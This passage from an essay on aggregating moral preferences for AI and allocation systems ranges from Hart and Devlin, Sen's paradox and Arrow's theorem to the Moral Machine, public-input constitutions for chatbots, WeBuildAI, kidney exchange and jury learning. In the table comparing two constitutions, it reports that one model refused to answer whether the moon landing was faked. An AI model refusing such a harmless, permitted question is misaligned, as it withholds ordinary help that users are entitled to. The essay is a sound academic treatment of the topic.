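British lawyers argued about this kind of discomfort after a 1957 government report recommended relaxing the criminal law on prostitution and "homosexual offences". *The Hart/Devlin Debate* describes the exchange that followed between Hart and the senior judge Patrick Devlin.

Devlin held that a society needs a shared morality as much as it needs a government, and may use the law to protect either. He wanted the law to allow as much individual freedom as possible, but he thought ordinary people's disgust was a sign that a practice had reached the limit of what should be tolerated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he denied that anyone could mark out in advance areas of morality that the law must never enter.

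Hart defended a modified version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits society to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. He said Devlin had no evidence that societies fall apart when people break their sexual rules in private. A society's morality can change without the society ending. Parliament legalised sex between men in private in England and Wales in 1967, and society there did not fall apart, though a follower of Devlin could say that it became a different society.

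Hart also considered people who are distressed merely by knowing that others are doing something they think wrong. If the law protected them from that distress, he argued, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously objected to. His argument is a better response to the sum than reducing the 0.1. The strangers' discomfort may be real, but it consists of their objection to what the woman does with her own body, so a system that counts it as a harm gives them authority over her body.

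Hart accepted laws against public indecency because he distinguished people who have to see a thing from people who only know about it. A company could draw the same line for an image generator. If someone asks for a recipe and gets a picture of a corpse, her disgust is a good reason to change the system. Her neighbour's disgust at hearing that a horror writer somewhere is making such pictures for himself is a much weaker reason.

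One version of Devlin's argument does apply to hospitals. If people were so appalled by the bed rule that they stopped giving blood, patients would die. That would be harm in Hart's sense, and the hospital could check its records to see whether donations were falling. Even then, the hospital would be giving way to the donors because it needed their blood, and equally strong objections from people with nothing to withhold would have had no effect.

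### Sen's paradox

External preferences can also cause problems for a group that agrees to let each member decide their own affairs. Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) with an example about a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

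| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether Prude reads a book is his own business, and he would rather not, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". Whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's business, and he wants to, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. By the *Pareto principle*, if everybody prefers one option to another, the group should too, so "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it".

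Together, these comparisons mean that "Prude" beats "Lewd", "Lewd" beats "nobody" and "nobody" beats "Prude", so whichever option a planner picks, another one beats it. Sen's theorem shows that no method can work for every possible set of preferences, always follow unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide one matter for themselves.

If Prude cared only about what he read, and Lewd only about what Lewd read, the cycle would disappear and Lewd would get the book. So their external preferences cause the cycle. Critics of Sen point out that the two men could sign a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. That would respect both men's rights, since each would give up his own voluntarily. But somebody would have to enforce the contract, because Prude would always rather put the book down. Sen thought that people who value liberty may have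 to give up the Pareto principle in such cases.

The paradox matters for systems that learn from people's rankings of outcomes, because a ranking like Prude's doesn't show which part concerns his own reading and which part concerns Lewd's. Developers who want to protect each person's own choices therefore have to specify those choices beforehand.

### What onlookers can contribute

A hospital can leave a stranger's distaste out of its count of moral reactions and still consider what she says. A reader abroad might notice that a rule based on expected years of life will usually put people with a muscle-wasting disease last, when the hospital had thought only about age. Her reaction is then useful as evidence, and the hospital should look into the point whether one reader or a million raised it.

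Citizens may also be entitled to a say in public rules. If a national health service is deciding whether to fund pig kidneys, voters can reasonably help to decide, because they pay for the service and might need it. Voting improves on adding up people's reactions because people get no extra votes for being more upset, and they settle the rule before they know which patient it will affect. Even so, a ballot doesn't separate what voters want for themselves from what they want for other people, which is partly why Dworkin wanted individual rights that a majority can't remove.

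This argument applies only to citizens of the country that makes the rule, so the readers abroad get no vote. It is harder to apply to a product sold in a hundred countries.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of public opinion on a machine's life-and-death choices is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues launched in 2016 and reported on in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). In each session, visitors made 13 choices about which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes would kill. The researchers varied nine features, including how many characters were in danger, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. They collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

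People most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status.

Countries fell into three broad clusters. The Western one included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan and several Muslim countries, and the Southern one included Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one. A manufacturer that followed these averages would have to program its cars to give higher priority to sparing old people in Japan than in France.

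The visitors chose to take part, and most were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. This may have skewed the result in favour of the young, although the researchers found that the preferences pointed the same way across age groups. A more serious problem is that the website made people choose, so its data can't distinguish those who think pensioners matter less from those who picked the child over the pensioner only because they had to. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that most people wanted cars to treat human lives equally when given that option.

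The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques objected in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019) that the game presents a single crash, whereas a manufacturer chooses a policy. A person might save the child in one crash and still not want to live in a city where every car is programmed to hit old people. The cases are also artificial, since a real car wouldn't know who had a good job or who was certain to die.

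Awad and colleagues thought governments should know the results so that they could prepare for public anger when a car's behaviour went against those results. They didn't claim that designers should follow them.

### The German commission

A year before those results came out, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister had rejected one of the strongest preferences. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, and most of its 14 members were experts in law, ethics and technology. Its 2017 guidelines strictly prohibit a car from choosing between victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting one victim against another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission agreed with the public that people come before animals.

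The commission's view rests on the equal dignity of every person, which German law doesn't leave to a majority. A defender of the Moral Machine could reply that people favor the young for a good reason, which is that a child who dies loses more of life than a pensioner does. That reason is also behind the bed rule and deserves an answer, but the vote didn't make it any better or worse.

The preference for high status shows why the public's vote can't settle how a machine should decide. The website's characters included executives and homeless people, and visitors tended to spare the executives. If a designer accepts the result on age because the public chose it, he has to accept the result on status too. If he accepts only one, he is relying on his own judgement about which preferences are respectable, and he could have done that without the website's 40 million decisions.

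### Anthropic's public constitution

Companies that make language models have asked people about general principles instead of crashes. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

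Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they thought irrelevant. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot couldn't do that. An AI agent that can send email could, so researchers might keep that statement today.

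An algorithm then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the groups that agreed with it:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B}).$$

The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.38, so the statement fails even though about three-quarters of all participants support it. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.74 and the statement passes.

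*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority too small or scattered for the algorithm to find. If wheelchair users made up 5% of each group and all of them opposed a statement that everyone else liked, the statement would score 0.90 and become a principle.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The public's constitution shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and its principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

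| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine measures | Higher on all nine measures |
| Asked whether the moon landing was faked | Explained why it was real | Refused to answer |

Public input changed the model's behaviour without making it less capable, but the researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its new constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is where most of the moral difficulty lies.

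The exercise had a much smaller effect on the product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. The constitution it published in January 2026 is a separate, much longer document. The 1,002 participants had no vote on what Anthropic would adopt.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI described pilot studies with about 1,000 people in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), then published a fuller exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), that August. The later study involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, all able to read English. The participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each saw between five and 20 requests that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

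OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score about 50%. The 80% also partly reflects how the model interprets a vague document. OpenAI points out that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, which could make the Model Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

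People disagreed with the Model Spec mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica.

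OpenAI had reasons to hold back. Participants compared answers to one request at a time, and someone who approves of one persuasive political message may not have thought about a million being sent before an election. They also ranked erotica without considering children's safety. But OpenAI never asked the participants about its final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted these reasons or agreed that the new rules matched what they had asked for.

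Sen's two readers would be a problem for this method too, because a participant who ranks an explicit story last may not want to read it herself or may not want others to read it. Dworkin would count only the first preference, so a company following him would have to ask her which she meant.

The Collective Intelligence Project has since run a series of international surveys called Global Dialogues, but no developer has to follow their results. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. That is a large claim when the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. The consultation is still better than none, because outsiders can see some of what the public wanted and ask why the company refused it. OpenAI has released the data, which makes this easier.

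### Which uses people accept

A hospital could get a rough idea of how onlookers would react to its system without polling them about it. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 US adults about 100 uses of AI, 12 per person. Participants ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated least acceptable, at 1.31.

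These five perceptions predicted 91.4% of the variation in the average ratings of the 100 uses, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. So a developer who shows that a system is safe and useful may still face objections that it is dishonest or unnatural. With the other perceptions held fixed, the predicted rating for a use by an organisation was 2.6 points lower if everyone called it unnatural than if nobody did. The equivalent drop for reduced accountability was 1.0 point.

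The 91.4% probably exaggerates how well perceptions explain acceptance, because someone who already hates an idea may rate it as risky for that reason. To guard against this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, and the five perceptions then predicted 46.6% of the variation. The model also predicts average ratings much better than individual ones. Differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so people disagreed considerably about the same use.

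A hospital can address some of these perceptions more easily than others. If people think the bed system reduces accountability, the hospital can name a doctor who will answer for each decision, and if they think it dishonest, the hospital can publish the rule. The perception that the system is "unnatural" is close to the repugnance that Kass trusted and Nussbaum didn't. The hospital can't do much about it, because by itself it doesn't identify anything to correct.

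People with more experience of AI accepted its uses somewhat more readily (a correlation of 0.22). Familiarity may reassure them, or people who approve of AI may use it more. If familiarity is the cause, many onlookers could come to accept the hospital's rule within a few years, even if it was unjust and never changed.

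## Combining moral reactions that conflict

Suppose the hospital group ignores distant onlookers and asks 100 of the people closest to the bed rule whether to keep it.

| Group | People asked | In favour | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Staff | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Patients and relatives | 60 | 24 | 40% |

If everybody has one vote, the rule loses by 45 votes to 55. If each group has equal weight, the hospital averages the three percentages and the rule wins with about 57%. If only patients and relatives count, because their lives are at stake, the rule loses again with 40%.

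Since the other two groups are both 40% in favour, the rule passes if the developers have more than a fifth of the total weight. They have a tenth if every person gets one vote and a third if every group gets equal weight. If the hospital separated doctors from nurses and patients from relatives, and each of these four groups was 40% in favour, weighting all the groups equally would give the developers exactly a fifth, and the vote would tie. So an official who knew roughly how people felt could determine the result by deciding how to group them.

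### Voting in a circle

The hospital could choose another rule, such as giving the bed to the patient whose chance of survival would improve more, or to whoever arrived first. Suppose now that each group agrees internally and has one vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Years of life | Chance of survival | First come |
| Staff | Chance of survival | First come | Years of life |
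| Patients and relatives | First come | Years of life | Chance of survival |

Two of the three groups prefer years of life to chance of survival, two prefer chance of survival to first come, first served, and two prefer first come, first served to years of life. So whichever rule the hospital adopts, two groups would prefer the same alternative.

A chair could end the argument by holding a vote between two of the rules and then a vote between the winner and the third. But the rule that the chair holds back until the second vote always wins. A chair who favored years of life would start with a vote between chance of survival and first come. Chance of survival would win that vote and then lose to years of life.

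Cycles needn't be common. If three people each ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would produce one. Real opinions aren't random and often follow patterns that prevent cycles. For example, if the only question is how much extra weight to give to youth, and everyone likes a weight less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting selects the middle voter's favourite.

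### Arrow's theorem

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer voting rule can't remove every difficulty of this kind. His theorem covers any rule that ranks three or more options for a group, accepts whatever rankings its members submit, and always produces a consistent result. Baum and Slavkovik list three conditions that no such rule can meet together:

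- **The Pareto principle.** As in Sen's paradox, the group follows unanimous preferences.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single person's ranking always becomes the group's.

Majority votes between pairs of options meet all three conditions, but they don't always produce a consistent ranking, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The *Borda rule* always produces one. With three options, it gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third. It fails the independence condition, which can be shown with a panel of five voters.

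| How the panel votes | Years of life | Chance of survival | First come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rank years, chance, first come; two rank chance, years, first come | 8 points | 7 points | 0 points |
| The same three don't change; the other two rank chance, first come, years | 6 points | 7 points | 2 points |

Two voters have moved "first come" up to second place. That rule still cannot win, but the panel's choice has switched from "years of life" to "chance of survival", even though all five people rank those two rules in the same order as before.

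The theorem means that designers have to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions, but it doesn't determine which one or show that every vote goes wrong. It doesn't apply to the 100 people's vote on the bed rule, because they had only two options. The choice of weights made that vote difficult, and a group that agreed on all of Arrow's conditions could still disagree about the weights.

### A council of arguments

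*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a system in which stakeholders' arguments compete, rather than one in which a majority decides what is moral. Each stakeholder supplies norms and the values behind them, and a program represents that stakeholder when a case comes up.

In their example, a smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. It can take no action, tell the parents, or tell the parents and call the police. The program builds five arguments.

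| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Tell the parents, and then don't call the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | The law | Call the police, because the behaviour is illegal | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | Don't call the police, because customers deserve privacy | Good of consumers, privacy |
| D | Teenager | The behaviour isn't illegal if the purpose is medical | None |
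| E | The home's observations | The purpose is recreational | None |

One argument *attacks* another if it contradicts the other's conclusion, assumptions or reasoning. The law's argument and each of the two arguments against calling the police attack each other. The teenager's argument attacks the law's, and the home's observation attacks the teenager's. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't attack each other and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. No argument attacks the home's observation, so the teenager's argument can't belong to any acceptable set. When the program makes each acceptable set as large as possible, two remain: the law's argument and the home's observation (B and E), for calling the police, and the two arguments against calling them and the home's observation (A, C and E), for not calling them.

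So far the program has narrowed the dispute without settling it. To choose between the sets, Liao and colleagues assume that legality ranks highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and health. They consider two principles for comparing the sets. Under the democratic principle, a set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Only the law's set contains legality, so the home calls the police. The elitist principle in effect compares the lowest-ranked value in each set, which is health in both, so the sets tie.

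Under the democratic principle, only the top value matters here, so whoever chooses it decides the case. Six values can be ranked in 720 orders. The 120 that start with legality lead to a call to the police, and the 120 that start with health produce a tie, because both sets promote health. The other 480 keep the police out.

Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply the values and rank them, but suggest that users could set the ranking where a system isn't critical. In a smart home, parents could then override the law by ranking autonomy first. The teenager has less influence than the parents or the law. The home's observation defeats the argument about medical use, and the teenager has no way to show that the observation is wrong.

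### Priority as a last resort

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, no longer build in a general ranking of values or stakeholders, because people may not agree on one. Their new example is a smart speaker in Norway whose recordings reveal a possible grave danger to society. The user's norms tell it to protect privacy but also to report such dangers. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission, and the law requires it to comply with European data-protection rules. The program can go through four steps:

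1. It works out what each stakeholder would conclude alone. Every pair of stakeholders conflicts.
2. It lets all the arguments attack each other. Two packages remain: collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy.
3. It builds new arguments by joining norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer accepts that registration in Norway counts as doing business there, and the law says that such businesses must follow the data-protection rules.
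4. It applies rules about which stakeholder has priority in which circumstances.

Pooling the norms at the third step makes things worse in this case, because it leaves three packages instead of two. In a variant where the law permits the speaker not to protect privacy, the third step resolves everything. The main example requires the fourth step, which gives the law priority over the user if there is a grave danger, and the user priority over the law if there isn't. The speaker obeys the law and reports the danger.

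These changes are improvements because priority comes last and can vary with the situation, and a stakeholder can't raise its own rank by relying on its own opinion of the facts. But Liao and colleagues still take the priority rules as given. If the user also outranked the law in dangerous cases, the same procedure would have the speaker protect the user's privacy and report nothing.

The method's main attraction is that it records the reasons for a decision. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) likewise suggests that argumentation may make an agent's decisions easier to explain to people. If the hospital took a vote, the son would learn only that he had lost. With this method, he could find out that his argument from arrival time had lost to an argument about years of life, and which priority had decided the outcome, though the hospital would still have to justify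 that priority.

### Combining reasons and combining people

Baum and Slavkovik distinguish *moral aggregation*, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision, from *social aggregation*, which combines different people's judgements or preferences. Someone deciding alone still needs moral aggregation. In their example, a social media company must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War.

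| | Shows a naked child | In the public domain | Historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the photograph | For | Neutral | Against |
| Leave it up | Against | For | For |

If the company counts the considerations in favour of each option, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is allowed. Polling users wouldn't solve this problem, because each user would still have to weigh the child's dignity against the historical record, and the company couldn't see how they did it.

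It also matters whether a group combines its members' reasons or their conclusions. Suppose three doctors agree that the bed rule is acceptable only if the hospital should count years of life and can predict them well enough.

| | Years are the right thing to count | The predictions are good enough | The rule is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second doctor | Yes | No | No |
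| Third doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group can accept a rule when its members vote on the reasons for it, yet reject the same rule when they vote on it directly. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it cannot be detected with a questionnaire that records only verdicts.

A further confusion concerns doubt. An engineer who isn't sure which moral view is right can weight each view by how probable she thinks it is. Baum and Slavkovik call this *uncertainty aggregation*. In a simple form, the value of an option *a* is

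$$u(a)=\sum_i p_i\,v_i(a),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a moral view and $v_i(a)$ is the option's value according to it. Suppose she is 60% sure that the hospital should count years and 40% sure that it should count lives. The younger patient would gain 12 expected years and a 0.3 higher chance of survival, and the older one 5 years and 0.5. If saving a life counts for as much as *k* years, the two options are equal when

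$$0.6 \times 12 + 0.4 \times 0.3k = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 0.5k,$$

which gives *k* = 52.5. Above that figure, the older patient gets the bed. So the engineer also needs an exchange rate between two moral views, and neither view supplies one.

The share of people who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is true, so it would be a mistake to take the probabilities from a poll and treat 45% support for the bed rule as a 45% chance that it is right. If the 100 people judged independently, as Condorcet assumed, each had a 60% chance of being right, and the engineer started from even odds, a result of 45 to 55 should leave her less than 2% confident in the rule.

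### WeBuildAI

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, is the best-known attempt to let stakeholders build a real allocation system. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that distribute it. Someone has to decide which organisation receives each donation, and the nearest one may not serve the people in greatest need.

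Participants in WeBuildAI each built a model of their priorities, either by choosing between pairs of recipients or by writing scoring rules. When a donation came in, the models ranked the possible recipients and the Borda rule combined the rankings. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which gives an early account of the project, describes hundreds of possible recipients and a few dozen voters, who were volunteers, staff, and representatives of donors and recipient organisations.

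The participants also decided how much each group should count. On average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the weight, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. So stakeholders who are free to set the weights may give the most to those who run the service. The participants may have had a good reason, since the staff saw the whole operation. But if the hospital's 100 people deferred to its developers even half as much, the bed rule would pass.

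Lee and colleagues report that the system sent more food to poorer areas than the charity's past decisions had, without longer journeys. Building the models also showed the staff that their own decisions had been inconsistent. These results are encouraging, but food donations are an easy case, because an organisation that misses one delivery can receive the next. The early list of voters also leaves out the people who eat the food, unless the recipient organisations speak for them.

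*The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that people are more willing to trust a system when they understand how and why it uses data. It also warns of "participation fatigue" if repeated consultations lead to nothing. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests extending WeBuildAI's approach to AI systems assembled from many people's models, whose rankings could be combined in a similar way. It stresses that collective governance wasn't put into practice, since the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves. It also raises the possibility of weighting votes by contribution. That may be fair among people who build a system together, but a patient who contributed no model would have no vote.

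### The kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but isn't a match. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors. An algorithm looks for the plan with the most transplants, and several plans often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2018), Rachel Freedman and colleagues used public judgements to break the ties.

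As in the method that *Moral AI* describes, they asked which features should matter before having people choose between two patients at a time. Nearly 300 people compared eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and otherwise healthy or with a history of cancer. The researchers gave each kind of patient a weight *w*, using a standard model in which the chance that people choose patient *i* over patient *j* is

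$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}.$$

If one patient has a weight of 1 and another 0.25, the model predicts that people will choose the former 80% of the time.

In simulations, using the weights significantly changed which kinds of patient got kidneys, compared with giving nobody priority. The order in which the weights ranked patients mattered, but their exact values made little further difference. Because the weights only broke ties, they never reduced the number of transplants. This is a sensible way to limit the influence of public judgements, but a patient who loses every tie may wait for years. The method also produces one set of weights for everybody, so the 20% who disagreed in the example have no separate influence on the outcome.

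Later studies cast doubt on how reliable people's answers are. For *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people the same questions about kidney patients ten times over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. Asking a question only once therefore doesn't show whether someone's answer is settled. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), by Vijay Keswani and colleagues, reports on 20 interviews. People used different methods to reach a decision, took shortcuts in complicated cases, changed their minds and sometimes lacked confidence in their answers. A formula that only weights a patient's features leaves most of this out. Twenty interviews can't show how common each habit is, but they explain why the same person might answer differently at another time.

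### Jury learning

When people label data for an AI system, a majority vote usually settles their disagreements. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative in *Jury Learning*. Their system predicts how each labeller would judge a new online comment, and whoever runs the system chooses the mix of people on a simulated jury of 12. They tested it on about 108,000 comments labelled by some 17,000 people.

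Suppose that 20% of labellers belong to a group that often suffers abuse, and that 80% of the labellers in this group would call a certain comment toxic, compared with only 30% of the others. On juries drawn at random, an average of 40% would call it toxic. If half the seats went to the targeted group, the average would be 55%, and the comment would probably be removed.

When practitioners chose their own juries, they picked diverse ones, and 14% of the system's decisions changed. Those decisions had depended on an unstated majority rule, but the change doesn't show that the new ones were better, because the method is meant for cases where people disagree about the right answer. The method also gives a great deal of power to whoever picks the jury. A moderator could use that power honestly, to seat the people whom abuse harms most, or dishonestly, to seat people who will give the answer he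 wants. Either way, outsiders can criticise his choice if he publishes it.

The simulated jurors need records of real people's judgements. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict how individuals would label texts. The models improved mostly by learning the habits of particular labellers, and learned little about how characteristics such as age and gender relate to judgement. So a company that wants to simulate a 72-year-old woman's judgement can't safely just tell a model to answer as one, and needs to have collected judgements from real women of that age.

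### When a few people bear most of the harm

Suppose another hospital asks its own 100 people about counting years of life. Three have a muscle-wasting disease that shortens their lives, so under the rule they would nearly always lose the bed. They vote against it. The other 97 split 60 to 37 in favour, mostly without strong feelings, and the rule passes by 60 to 40.

A *veto* would protect the three completely. Baum and Slavkovik accept that there may be principled reasons to let some people block a decision, such as a doctor's role or a representative's democratic mandate. But if every group that stood to lose had a veto, some group could block any new rule, and the hospital would keep its current one, however bad.

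A narrower veto can come from outside the vote. Around 1990, Oregon ranked medical treatments for its public insurance scheme, partly using a telephone survey in which residents rated life with various conditions. The US government rejected the plan in 1992 because it might discriminate against disabled people, and approved a revised one the following year. Disabled Oregonians' complaint could succeed without a majority behind it only because the law already recognised it.

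*Weighted votes* help only if the weights are large enough. The three patients would need eight votes each to defeat the rule. If the other 97 people had split 80 to 17, the patients would have needed 22 each. No fixed weight is sure to protect them. A hospital that adjusted the weight until they won would already have decided that they should win.

In *bargaining*, people trade concessions, and the result depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In this invented example, the majority gets 0 if there is no deal.

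| | Majority's result | The three patients' result | Product if no deal leaves the patients with 2 | Product if no deal leaves them with −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 10 | 3 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 13 = 130 |
| Rule with an exception for them | 6 | 6 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 6 × 16 = 96 |

The patients get the exception if they can manage without a deal, but not if having no deal would be a disaster for them. Bargaining therefore tends to fail the people who most need protection, unless somebody first improves what they would be left with if the talks broke down.

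*Deliberation* gives the three a chance to change people's minds. Many of the 60 may never have thought about the disease, and hearing from someone who has it could help the three more than extra votes would. Eleven people would have to switch to defeat the rule. But the three may be too ill to attend, or less practised at speaking than the hospital's managers. If the three persuade nobody, the group still has to vote, and they lose as before.

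Some newer methods try to give minorities a share of the results. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a ranking rule meant to make a sequence of decisions proportional. If a quarter of 412 Food Rescue's voters cared most about distance, proportionality would give their view about a quarter of the influence over many deliveries. Losing one decision matters less there because the same people are present for the next delivery, but a patient in intensive care who loses one decision will probably die before the other view prevails.

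*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) adapts a method for dividing public money in which each voter controls an equal part of a virtual budget, and a project goes ahead when its supporters can together pay for it. In the paper's version, participants also set weights for broad values, which receive parts of the budget too, and everyone gets a receipt showing how their share was spent. If a million pounds were divided equally among 100 voters, the three patients would control £30,000, which might buy breathing equipment that the majority would never have thought of. The method can't share out something indivisible, such as a bed.

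### Exaggeration

A hospital might try to protect the three patients by counting how strongly people feel. If it asked everyone to rate the rule from 0 to 10, the patients' zeros would outweigh several mild approvals. But anyone who understood this would have a reason to exaggerate their rating.

Rankings don't prevent this. In the panel of five, the two voters who preferred chance of survival could insincerely rank "first come" second and so get the rule they wanted. Baum points to work by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite in the 1970s, which showed that under common conditions no voting method can remove the incentive for such tactics. Their theorem applies to methods that pick one winner from at least three possible winners, without leaving anything to chance or giving one person all the power. It shows that voters can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences, but it doesn't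 show that most voters will know when they can.

Under *quadratic voting*, each person gets the same number of credits to use across many issues. Casting *v* votes on one issue takes *v*² credits, so expressing a stronger opinion takes disproportionately more credits. With 100 credits, a person could cast ten votes on one issue or one vote on each of 100 issues. If the three patients used all their credits on the bed rule, they would cast 30 votes between them. If everyone else cast one vote each, the patients and the 37 other opponents would defeat the 60 supporters by 67 votes to 60.

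The method measures how much people will give up to get their way, not how much a decision harms them. Three people who wanted foreigners to go last could buy 30 votes just as easily. A patient with several urgent problems would also have to divide her credits among them, while someone with a comfortable life could spend all his on a single cause.

### Changing who gets counted

In his paper on manipulation, Baum defines the term broadly, as anything people do to alter society's combined values so that the outcome suits them better. Exaggerating a vote is only one example. People can manipulate a system while designing it or after it is running, through any of the three design decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation.

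| | When designing the system | Once it is running |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill opponents or frighten them away |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force people to adopt other values |
| Aggregation | Draw group boundaries to suit one side | Baum treats this as a change to the design |

On this definition, teaching ethics is also manipulation, because it changes what people value. Baum accepts this and says that some manipulation is good. The word is then less useful as an accusation, but the definition makes clear that a system can't learn which influences to resist from the values those influences have shaped.

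A designer can also manipulate a result without doing anything that looks improper. The hospital had three defensible ways to count its 100 people. If the company worked out that giving each group equal weight favoured its rule, and then defended that method as a matter of principle, nobody could tell its reasoning from a sincere argument for fairness. Baum compares such manipulation to authoritarian governments holding sham elections to look legitimate. The hospital could make it harder by committing to a counting method before anyone knows how the groups will vote.

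In Baum's most extreme example, a country builds a powerful AI that will follow the values of everybody alive, and a rival kills that country's people so that the AI will follow the rival's values. If only the living have standing, leaving out the dead is not an error in the count. Objecting to the killing therefore requires a law or moral theory that doesn't depend on the count. For this reason, one of Baum's suggestions is a hybrid, in which a separate ethical standard limits what the combined values can lead to. He notes that past killings have already changed whose values would be counted. Without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, he argues, a worldwide count today might put more value on nature and future generations.

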